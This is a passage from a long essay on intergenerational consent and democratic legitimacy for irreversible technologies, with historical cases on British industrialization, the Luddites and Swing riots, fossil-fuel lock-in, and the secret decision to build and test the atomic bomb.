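In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (2021), the Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries starts from the principle that people should have a say in a law before they are subject to it, then asks whether the living can subject later generations to law at all. He defines ruling people as both making rules for them and enforcing those rules, and the dead cannot enforce anything. If Armenia passed a law today requiring a ceremony in 2115, Armenians could abolish it in 2114. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead can rule through intermediaries, when later officials treat inherited laws as binding and have the power to enforce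 them.

Inventors don't give orders to later users, so they do not rule them on either account. Gosseries doesn't think this settles the matter. Destroying an island keeps future visitors away more surely than a law against landing on it. If people had a right to a say only over laws, he points out, the living would need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice creams but not to decide whether humanity survives. He thinks effects as large as lock-in or extinction would call for involving future people, if that were possible. Since it is not, that leaves democratic approval among the living, and duties of justice and morality towards those who come later.

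In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman (2025) disputes two claims from Gosseries's book *What is intergenerational justice*. The first is that today's decisions cannot be democratically legitimate towards future people, because future people cannot authorize them. Beckman replies that a representative can sometimes be legitimate by democratic standards without authorization. The second is that today's decisions govern future people. Beckman replies that governing people takes more than imposing burdens on them. It requires de facto authority, which roughly means that people generally comply with one's directives, and he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have it over another.

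If the first reply is right, the living may be able to meet democratic standards of legitimacy in how they treat future people. If the second is right, they have no democratic duty to meet those standards, though they may still have duties of justice.

Gosseries has to assume that a decision can be democratically legitimate towards people only if they authorize it themselves. This standard is demanding, since parents and courts act on behalf of small children every day. He must also assume that people who bear a heavy enough burden should have a say, even when nobody has commanded them.

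Beckman's first reply requires some way, other than authorization, to tell a genuine representative from someone who only claims to speak for the unborn. Goodin suggests that guardians must know the interests of the people they represent and be willing to act on them. Hyams (2022), in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, proposes choosing representatives whom future generations would hypothetically accept because those representatives share similar experiences and want to act on their behalf. On this basis, the best candidates are communities that climate change has already harmed. A wholly new technology may have no such community, since nobody has yet lived with its effects.

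The second reply assumes that commands raise a question of democratic legitimacy that other constraints do not. Germany's Constitutional Court took a broader view of what can restrict freedom in a 2021 ruling that Gosseries quotes. It held that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights because the emissions it allowed until 2030 left so few options for later years. But the people who brought that case were alive and, unlike the unborn, could go to court.

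If authorization has to come from future people, they cannot authorize a decision to stop a technology any more than a decision to develop it. A generation born without vaccines because its ancestors had banned them would not have consented to the ban. The lack of consent from the unborn is therefore no reason to prefer either decision. But later people can usually lift a ban if the knowledge survives, whereas they may be unable to undo a technological transition.

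## Industrialization in Britain, 1760 to 1850, when objections were made and overruled

Nobody decided that Britain should industrialize, just as nobody had decided that Anatolia should take up farming. Inventors, merchants and mill owners made thousands of separate choices. But they also relied on Parliament to divide up common land, punish people who broke machines and repeal old laws that restricted their use. Workers whose livelihoods were at stake could see this happening, and many objected.

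### A Parliament that few people elected

The Reform Act of 1832 raised the number of people who could vote in England and Wales from about 366,000 to about 650,000, according to The Open University's *Parliamentary reform*. The share of adult men who could vote rose from roughly 10% to 18%. Women had voted only on rare occasions, and the Act formally excluded them, so the share of all adults who could vote rose from about 5% to 9%.

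Even people with a vote often had no chance to use it. *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, a guide from the eighteenth-century elections project ECPPEC, notes that most elections were uncontested. In the mid-eighteenth century, the borough of Gatton had two voters. Manchester and Birmingham had no MPs of their own until the 1832 reform, which gave industrializing English towns 63 new MPs, according to History of Parliament's *The 1832 Reform Act* (2025).

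Most workers still had no vote after the reform. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, calculates that at most 16.6% of adult men in the United Kingdom were registered to vote in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, because some men were registered more than once. In the iron town of Merthyr Tydfil, at most one man in 16 could vote.

Parliament's decisions about machines were therefore lawful but lacked democratic authorization. People without a vote could still petition, and many did.

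### Common land and old laws

Enclosure turned open fields and commons into separate private holdings. The UK Parliament counts more than 5,200 enclosure Acts between 1604 and 1914, covering 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England. About four fifths of this enclosure happened in two bursts between 1760 and 1815.

Parliament wanted evidence that local people supported an enclosure, but it measured their support by the value of the land they owned. It therefore did not count the views of a labourer who grazed a cow on the common but owned no land. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that enclosure made farm labourers worse off on average. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) argues that enclosure did not drive them off the land, and notes that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Both can be true, since a family could lose its grazing and remain in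 the village.

Parliament also removed laws that had protected workers from machines. A law of 1551 banned gig mills, which raise the surface of woollen cloth so that shearmen can trim it smooth. In 1806 weavers in Gloucestershire complained to Parliament that employers had broken the laws protecting the trade, calling them obsolete. According to their petition in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the employers had tried and failed to get almost all these laws suspended or repealed, then obtained a temporary suspension at the very end of the 1803 session.

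A House of Commons committee began its *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* by saying that the trade was not in decline. In 1809 Parliament repealed almost 40 laws on wool, according to the encyclopedia article *Woollen Manufacture Act 1810*. Another article, *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*, lists the ban on gig mills among them.

Five years later Parliament abolished the Elizabethan apprenticeship rules, which had made it harder for employers to replace trained workers with untrained ones. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, gives a count of 300,000 signatures on petitions against repeal and 2,000 on petitions in favour. The number against was almost as large as the electorate of England and Wales. Petitions don't measure public opinion as a poll would, and the MP who proposed repeal argued in Hansard that juries had long been reluctant to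 convict anyone under the old law. But Parliament almost certainly knew what the workers wanted.

### The Luddites

In 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames in the name of Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. Machine-breaking spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year, and isolated attacks continued until 1816. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* notes that the Luddites also petitioned, held public protests, and wrote to officials and manufacturers.

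The Nottinghamshire knitters had used frames for generations. They objected less to machinery itself than to employers who used wide frames to make cheap goods, replace skilled workers and drive down wages. Yorkshire's shearmen objected to gig mills and shearing frames themselves, because these machines did the work the shearmen had trained for. *The Industrial Revolution* adds that the woollen trade had little hope of expanding, so displaced men could not count on new jobs in it.

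In February 1812 the House of Lords debated a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. According to Hansard, the Earl of Liverpool, a minister, argued that terror might succeed where lesser penalties had failed, and that Parliament could review the law because it was temporary. The poet Lord Byron, in his first speech to the Lords, asked for an inquiry before the bill was passed. He complained that Parliament would deliberate for years over relief proposals, but "a death-bill must be passed offhand". He also claimed that a tenth of the aid Britain had sent to Portugal would have made force unnecessary.

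The Lord Chancellor replied that the frame-breakers had misunderstood their own interests, since better machinery benefited them. Lord Lauderdale agreed, predicting that the machinery would very soon increase the demand for labour. The bill became law. Under the UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act*, forcing entry into a house or shop with intent to break a frame was enough for a conviction.

Meanwhile, the knitters sought a law of their own. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, and a committee lobbied for more than five months for a bill to regulate their dealings with employers and ban a type of cheap stocking they considered shoddy. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it in one afternoon, on 24 July 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate. Liverpool, by then prime minister, said Britain owed its superiority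 in trade to machinery. Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would lead employers to dismiss workers whenever trade was slack, and that a ban would deprive buyers of a product they wanted. Even Lord Holland, who had opposed the death penalty in February, spoke against the bill.

These were serious arguments, and some economists would make them today. But the knitters had used a lawful procedure to ask for limited regulation, and they had no representative in the chamber that refused it.

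The government sent about 13,000 troops to restore order, according to EBSCO. According to the Victorian Web, a court in Nottingham sentenced seven Luddites to transportation for life in March 1812. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The Luddites had also threatened informers with death in a proclamation in Ludd's name. Frame-breaking had largely stopped by December 1812, partly because of the repression and partly because trade had improved. Parliament replaced the Act a year later, and Hansard records that Holland welcomed its repeal.

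The quiet that followed is poor evidence of tacit consent. Workers could still petition, but petitions had failed, and those who objected more forcefully risked death.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began rioting in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The rioters' main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the job of five.

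The machines, a poor harvest, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium could all have contributed to the riots. To measure the machines' role, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned them, added machines named in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead, because a farmer who feared a riot might decide not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest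 before 1830, and similar shares of farm workers and spending on poor relief.

By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. One reason it is so high is that most machines were never recorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement mentioning one. If one machine in nine was recorded, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. Growing wheat might also have encouraged unrest in some other way, so the evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than the evidence for how many riots each machine caused.

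The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. These results, which Caprettini and Voth call tentative, suggest that people resisted most where they had the fewest alternatives.

A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out few of them. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Refusal could delay the use of a machine, at least where farmers had plenty of cheap labour.

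### Why Parliament did not block machines

Earlier English rulers had sometimes taken the workers' side. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting frame in 1589 because she feared it would ruin hand knitters.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers an explanation for the change. He argues that rulers before industrialization had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and risked rebellion if they allowed them. Craft guilds were also powerful enough to resist. By the late eighteenth century, merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained political influence. Competition between states had also grown, so a government that blocked machines risked losing trade and military strength to its rivals. British governments came to worry more about foreign competition than about unrest at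 home.

The debates of 1812 fit this account well. Liverpool spoke of Britain's lead over other nations, and Holland warned that meddling laws had destroyed manufacturing in countries he had visited. The earlier half of the account needs some qualification, because banning a machine did not always end its use. London clothworkers were still complaining about gig mills in the reign of Charles I, some 80 years after Parliament banned the mills.

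Frey's explanation also implies that the earlier rulers gave way to workers because they feared riots, not because they sought consent. They had less reason to protect people who were too scattered or weak to threaten them. Once governments feared foreign competitors more than riots, workers lost that protection and had no vote to replace it.

### Who paid, and when

Wage records test Lauderdale's prediction that machines would soon benefit the workers. Allen calculates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12% on the economic historian Charles Feinstein's estimates. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Over a working life of 40 years, real wages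 would rise by about 8% at the earlier rate of growth and about 71% at the later rate.

Allen argues that new machines made capital more valuable, which raised the rate of profit from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of this profit. Once investment had caught up with what the new technology required, wages grew along with output.

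Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this. He recalculates Allen's 46% as 39%, and sets out several competing estimates of how much real wages grew:

| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

By Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker, so there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these figures, and Allen rejects them. But Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Manufactured goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so wages did better relative to the prices of what Britain produced than relative to workers' cost of living.

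Population growth makes it harder to blame machines for the stagnation of wages. Crafts estimates that Britain's pre-industrial economy could absorb population growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, which in earlier times would have cut wages by about 25%. Instead, wages rose by about 12%. Bouscasse (2025) also attributes the stagnation to rapid population growth. Machines may therefore have kept the average worker from becoming poorer, even though they raised wages only slightly.

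Average wages are a poor measure of what happened to a knitter whose trade was disappearing. They also leave out people abroad, including the enslaved workers in the American South who grew much of the cotton for British mills.

Heights are another source of evidence, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. *Height, Health and History* (Floud, Wachter and Gregory, 1990) uses military records to argue that British men became taller until about the 1820s, then shorter for several decades as towns grew. Other researchers date the decline earlier. The records are also an uneven sample, since better civilian wages could leave the army with poorer, shorter recruits. Still, a decline in the crowded towns of the 1830s and 1840s would not be surprising.

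A knitter who was 30 in 1812 was 58 in 1840, when wages began to keep up with output. His great-grandchildren, working in 1900, could expect more than twice the real wage of 1840, and these gains lasted. Without machines, population growth might have left his family even poorer. These are good reasons to be glad Britain industrialized.

The later gains do much less to justify how Parliament treated the knitter. He got almost none of them, and nobody can give him a share now. His sacrifice was also unlike those that parents often make for their descendants, because other people imposed it on him, and some of them profited from it at once.

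Madison's objection to unnecessary burdens applies here. If Allen is right that profits paid for the investment behind later wages, a large general rise in wages might have slowed growth. Helping displaced knitters and shearmen would have cost far less. Parliament was able to compensate people whose livelihoods it changed. When it voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The higher wages of the workers' great-grandchildren are a reason to have allowed the machines, but not to have refused relief to the people the machines displaced.

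### Industrialization by order in the Soviet Union

British governments mostly refused to stop industrialization, whereas the Soviet government ordered it. The first Five-Year Plan, begun in 1928, set targets for coal, steel and machinery. The state then forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the growing cities and to trade abroad for equipment.

Many peasants killed their animals rather than hand them over, and some rebelled. The government, which nobody could vote out, deported or shot large numbers of people it considered opponents. Millions died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, especially in Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

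Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) uses an economic model of Soviet industrialization and finds that industry would have grown almost as fast if peasants had kept their farms and sold their grain on the market. If so, the planners did not need to cause the worst of the suffering to achieve their own aims. The Soviet case also shows that a central authority's deliberate decision can involve less consent than the scattered choices of mill owners.

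### What became fixed and what voters could still change

England's population grew from 8.3 million in 1801 to about 11.5 million in 1820. Crafts estimates that Britain then had about 35% more people than its pre-industrial economy could have supported without wages falling, which for England alone would be about three million people. Later in the century Britain bought large amounts of American grain and paid for its imports partly by exporting manufactured goods, many made with coal power. A return to handwork would have left it with less to sell abroad and more people than it could feed. Each generation that grew up in factory towns also had fewer people who knew the old trades.

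Even so, Parliament could have passed the knitters' bill in 1812. Banning one kind of cheap stocking would have cost some buyers and exporters money, but it would not have caused a famine. The workers objected early enough that meeting their demands would have done fairly little economic damage.

Parliament could still change working conditions long after industrialization had become practically irreversible. An Act of 1802 was meant to protect the health and morals of apprentices in cotton mills. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in these mills to ten hours a day. Most factory workers could not vote in any of those years, so they had to rely on petitions, protests and sympathetic MPs.

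The vote spread slowly. Caprettini and Voth argue that the Swing riots helped bring about a period of political reform. About a million men in England and Wales had the vote before the 1867 Reform Act, and about two million had it afterwards, according to UK Parliament's *1832 The Great Reform Act*. Trade unions gained legal recognition in 1871, and women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. By then voters could change working hours, safety rules and taxes on profits, but they could no longer give up factories without losses they would not have accepted.

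## Fossil fuels, 1865 to 2026, a dependence that deepened after the warnings

In 1865, when Britain's factory towns depended on coal, the economist William Stanley Jevons asked in *The Coal Question* how long the country could keep using more of it every year. He expected coal to cost more as miners dug deeper, not the mines to run empty. He thought manufacturing would then move to countries where coal was cheaper, Britain's growth would stop, and many of its people would have to emigrate.

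The danger came from compound growth. The geologist Edward Hull estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. At the 1861 rate of use, 86 million tons a year, that would last about 965 years. But consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it every 20 years, and at that rate the same coal would last only about 103 years. (Solving 86 × (1.035ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.035 = 83,000 gives n ≈ 103.)

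A writer in The Spectator argued in May 1866 that the living had no duty to posterity beyond using coal as economically as possible. Jevons had already explained why greater efficiency might not save coal. An engine that gets more work out of a ton of coal makes coal worth using for more purposes, so total consumption can rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Jevons also described lock-in, though not by that name. "It is easy to set a boulder rolling on the mountain-side", he wrote, but perilous to try to stop it. A century of cheap coal had brought more jobs, more marriages and a larger population, which would suffer if growth ended.

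### What Parliament thought it owed posterity

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then an MP, discussed the book in the House of Commons on 17 April 1866. According to Hansard, he compared Britain to a man who inherits a mortgaged estate consisting mostly of a mine that will run out in his lifetime. Mill said it would be dishonourable for the man to spend the proceeds on riotous living and leave the debt to his children. He therefore wanted Britain to pay off its national debt while it still had cheap coal.

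Mill also answered the old joke that posterity has done nothing for us. He argued that earlier people founded schools, made laws and wrote books partly because they cared about those who would come later. The living cannot repay them, so the living should pass the benefit on. Like Jefferson, Mill saw the inheritance as a loan. The next speaker, a farmer named Read, complained that this had nothing to do with the malt tax, the subject of the debate.

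William Gladstone, who was in charge of the government's finances, devoted much of his budget speech on 3 May to the same problem. Hansard's *The Financial Statement* records him arguing that if coal became expensive, workers and investors could leave for America but land could not, so landowners would be left paying the national debt of about £800 million. He proposed converting £24 million of it into payments that would end in 1885, so that later generations would not inherit their difficulties "in their worst form".

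Gladstone disapproved of limiting coal use by law. Jevons considered a tax, an export duty and rules against wasteful engines, and rejected them all as breaches of industrial freedom. Both men thought the living should go on using the cheap coal but compensate their descendants for using it up.

Gladstone's concern for the unborn is easy to overstate. He already believed Britain should reduce the debt, and *The Coal Question* strengthened that conviction, according to *Frightening the ‘Landed Fogies’* (1991). His warning about land also appealed to the interests of living landowners. The sum was small, at £24 million or about 3% of the total debt. Other expenses used up the surplus in 1866, and his rival Benjamin Disraeli revived a simpler version of the plan the next year. One MP likened it to a schoolboy offering half his pocket money towards the national debt, according to Hansard's *Ways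 and Means*.

Parliament also asked for a Royal Commission on Coal. Its terms of reference, printed in Hansard, covered how much coal remained, how fast consumption might grow and whether anyone was wasting it, but not what the living owed to later generations. In 1871 the commissioners put the accessible coal at 146,480 million tons. This would last 110 years if consumption kept accelerating, 276 years if consumption rose by three million tons each year, or 360 years if growth in consumption per head tailed off. The Spectator's *The Exhaustion of Coal* suggested that some would see this as "the first example in history" of national policy looking more than a generation or two ahead.

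Some contemporaries thought it foolish to look so far ahead. The Spectator's *A coalowner on coal* (2019), a reprint of an article from June 1866, accepted that politicians might legislate for their grandchildren, but not for people a thousand years in the future whose circumstances nobody could foresee.

That objection has some merit. Growth of 3.5% a year implied that Britain would use 2.6 billion tons of coal in 1961, but it mined about 190 million that year, and output had peaked in 1913 at under 300 million. According to the preface to the third edition of Jevons's book, both this commission and a later one mistook such figures for a prophecy, and Jevons had indeed used them to show that growth could not continue. But he also doubted that anyone would find a substitute for coal, and oil and gas later replaced much of it.

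Jevons and Gladstone worried that later people would have too little coal, but the greater danger was how much people would burn. Paying off a debt still helps descendants who face a different problem, because they can spend the savings on whatever they need. It would not have prevented the damage, though, and a generation that does not know what harm it is doing cannot judge how much compensation is enough.

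### Whether anyone chose coal

Jevons concluded that Britain had to make a "momentous choice between brief greatness and longer continued mediocrity". Yet he had rejected every law that might have slowed the use of coal, and he doubted that a free country could stop such a movement once it had begun. Without such laws, the choice would fall to thousands of separate mine owners, manufacturers and householders.

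The historian Andreas Malm argues in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that one group, British cotton manufacturers, did make a consequential choice when they turned from water to steam in the 1820s and 1830s, although water was often cheaper. A water mill had to stand beside a suitable river, often in a remote valley where the owner had to house his workers and could not easily replace them. With steam, he could build in a town full of people looking for work. Once Parliament began to limit working hours, water mill owners also found it harder to make up time lost when rivers ran low.

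E. A. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) emphasizes energy itself. An economy that gets its heat from wood and its power from muscle can grow only as far as its land allows, and coal removed that limit. Coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in the early eighteenth century, mostly as heat, long before steam engines drove cotton mills. Labor discipline cannot explain why households burned coal instead of expensive wood, because they had no workforce to control.

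Malm replies that powering factories with coal tied economic growth to fossil fuels in a way that heating homes with it did not. His account is plausible for cotton, but it explains less about ironworks, railways and steamships, where coal had large practical advantages. Communist governments also built their industries on coal, though by then they could copy an established technology.

If Malm is right, identifiable people chose steam over a workable alternative, partly to gain power over their workers. That would make some of the later harm look more like Madison's "unnecessary burdens". But each owner chose an engine for his own mill. Even on Malm's account, nobody decided that all of society should depend on coal, and nobody asked the workers or the wider public.

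### What people knew about the climate

In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Climate scientists now estimate about 3°C.

This discovery about the climate was hardly a warning. Arrhenius was mainly trying to explain the ice ages, and his paper did not predict that burning fossil fuels would cause warming. He welcomed the prospect when he did predict it, and the magazine Distillations quotes his 1908 hope of "more equable and better climates", especially in the colder parts of the world. If someone had explained the science to Swedish voters that year and asked for their consent, they might well have given it.

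By 1965 American government scientists were more worried. In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report to President Lyndon Johnson, his science advisers estimated that the air would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 (the actual increase was about 15%). They warned that the resulting changes in climate could harm people. They suggested studying ways to counteract these changes, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel.

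Exxon's scientists began projecting global warming in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the test allowed for differences between expected and actual carbon dioxide levels. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

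In public, ExxonMobil emphasised doubt. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". The company rejects the conclusion that it misled people, and says its understanding developed along with that of other scientists.

The knowledge was also available outside Exxon. The 1965 report was public, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, issued its first assessment in 1990. Two years later, more than 150 countries signed a treaty on climate change. Rounded figures from the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, show that emissions still kept rising.

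| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius publishes his calculation | 1.5 billion tonnes |
| 1965 | Science advisers report to Johnson | 11 billion tonnes |
| 1990 | First IPCC assessment | 23 billion tonnes |
| 2025 | Ten years after the Paris climate agreement | 38 billion tonnes |

People released more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide after 1990. Misleading advertising may have weakened support for earlier action, and it makes it harder to say that the public gave informed consent. But ignorance cannot explain most of these emissions. The people who made the decisions got the heat, transport and electricity, while much of the damage would fall on people who were too young to vote, lived elsewhere or were not yet born.

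### Warming that outlasts the emissions

Burning fossil fuels is irreversible in a way that factory work is not. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, modelled what would happen if emissions rose and then stopped. The oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would tend to cool the surface, but they would also absorb less and less heat, which would tend to keep the surface warm. These effects would roughly cancel, so temperatures would not fall much for at least 1,000 years.

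They calculated that if carbon dioxide peaked above 600 parts per million this century, the expansion of warming seawater would eventually raise sea levels by at least 0.4 to 1 metre. Melting ice would add to that. The carbon dioxide level in 2025 was about 425 parts per million.

People could later try to reverse the warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The IPCC's central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would therefore require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes, or nearly six years of emissions at the 2025 rate. At $100 a tonne, which is well below what most carbon-removal machines now cost to use, this would cost $22 trillion. In Andrae's terms, the warming is irreversible in practice, though perhaps not strictly.

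*Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (Matthews and Solomon, 2013) points out that the physics does not commit anyone to further emissions. In most models, carbon dioxide would cause little further warming if people stopped emitting it. Each generation inherits the warming its predecessors caused, but it can still decide how much to add.

### Carbon lock-in

Giving up fossil fuels is expensive because people have built so much that runs on them. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) describes how technologies and institutions reinforce each other. When more people drive, car makers can produce cars more cheaply, and governments build more roads. Petrol stations open, suburbs spread, and engineers train to work on engines. Drivers, oil companies and road builders then lobby for policies that suit them. A new kind of vehicle has to compete with the car and with the infrastructure,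 skills and policies that support it.

One way to measure this lock-in is to add up the emissions that existing equipment would produce over a normal lifetime. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that planned power plants would add 188 billion. It estimates that people could still emit 420 to 580 billion tonnes while keeping warming to 1.5°C.

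The IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated almost the same total emissions from existing equipment, 660 billion tonnes. By the end of 2025, the Global Carbon Project estimated that the world could emit 170 billion more tonnes and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate.

The word "committed" somewhat overstates how fixed these emissions are. Tong and colleagues' estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, mainly because nobody knows how long owners will run their equipment or how heavily they will use it. A government can close a coal plant after 20 years instead of 40 if somebody bears the cost.

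Fossil fuels supplied about four fifths of the world's energy in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Their share was about the same in 1990, and total energy use has since grown by well over half.

Britain shows that a country can still escape part of this dependence. Coal produced about 40% of its electricity in 2012, and its last coal power station closed in September 2024, after a carbon tax had made coal less profitable and wind power had become cheaper. Britain still relies heavily on oil and gas. But nobody had to go hungry for it to give up coal power, as most people would if they gave up farming. This suggests that dependence on fossil fuels is easier to reverse than the warming they have already caused.

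### Two courts on the freedom of later people

On 24 March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court issued the ruling that Gosseries quotes, on who should bear the burden of giving up fossil fuels. A 2019 law required Germany to cut emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, but specified too little for the years after that. Several groups of mostly young people argued that this violated their rights.

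The court agreed with them on one point. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly, so a sudden limit on emissions would restrict almost every kind of freedom. The German constitution requires the state to protect the climate, so emissions must eventually stop. Using an estimate by the government's environmental advisers, the court found that the law could leave less than a billion tonnes of emissions for all the years after 2030. Even at the reduced 2030 rate, Germany would emit that much in about two years.

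The judges therefore treated the law as already threatening future freedom. They held that one generation may not use up most of the allowance with little sacrifice and leave the next to make drastic cuts. They also observed that elections encourage short-term thinking and that future generations have no voice in today's politics. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

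The ruling gives future people only limited protection. The court rejected the claim that the state had already failed in its duty to protect life and health. It also held that people not yet born have no enforceable individual constitutional rights, although the state's general duty of protection extends to them. The judges told the existing parliament to plan further ahead and share the burden more fairly, but they did not say that future people must consent.

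The International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations on 23 July 2025. The United Nations General Assembly had requested it after a campaign that Pacific law students began and Vanuatu led. The judges unanimously found that states must take appropriate steps to prevent significant harm to the climate under general international law as well as treaties, so a state that withdraws from the Paris Agreement still has obligations. A state that fails to control emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act and may owe compensation for any resulting harm.

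The court also said that governments should take the interests of future generations into account. It described the present generation as a trustee that should pass on dignified living conditions. But it used this idea mainly to interpret other legal duties. It did not give future people their own right to sue, or a veto over what governments do now. The opinion is not binding, and its effect depends on living people and existing states bringing cases and on governments being willing to comply.

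## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 2026, a secret decision and knowledge that cannot be recalled

A small group decided to build the atomic bomb, whereas society came to depend on coal without anyone deciding that it should. In August 1939, eight months after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an enormously powerful bomb. Roosevelt approved a full research effort in October 1941 and limited discussion of policy to himself and five others.

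The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Most of Congress didn't know what it was paying for either. The War Department hid the project's funding in broad army budget lines, and in 1944 it told a handful of congressional leaders what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the plants in 1943, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned the details on 25 April 1945, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

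In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. None of its eight members held elected office. They recommended that the United States use it "at the earliest opportunity", without warning, on a military target next to homes (quoted in Ptak, 2008).

The decision had some democratic authorization. Truman had been on the winning ticket in 1944, and Congress had declared war on Japan. But the voters and nearly all their representatives had approved the war without knowing about the weapon.

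### Britain's veto and New Mexico's ranchers

The United States did need one foreign government, Britain's, to agree before it used the bomb. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943 (US State Department, *Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration*). They promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*). Britain formally consented on 4 July 1945.

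Prior consent was therefore possible even for the most secret project of the war, at least for an ally whose scientists and early research the Americans wanted. But very few people gave that consent. Churchill did not consult his full cabinet, and neither Parliament nor Congress knew about the agreement. Leading senators were indignant when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto. Britain gave it up the next year.

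Twelve days after Britain consented, the US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles, and some ranching families lived about 12 miles away. The army neither asked nor warned them. It had plans for an evacuation but did not order one, and it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Fallout landed on pastures and on roofs from which families collected their drinking water. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

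The army could not have obtained informed consent without revealing the secret, but it could have moved the nearest families away under some pretext. They would have been safer, though they still would not have consented to the test.

### Whether the bomb would ignite the air

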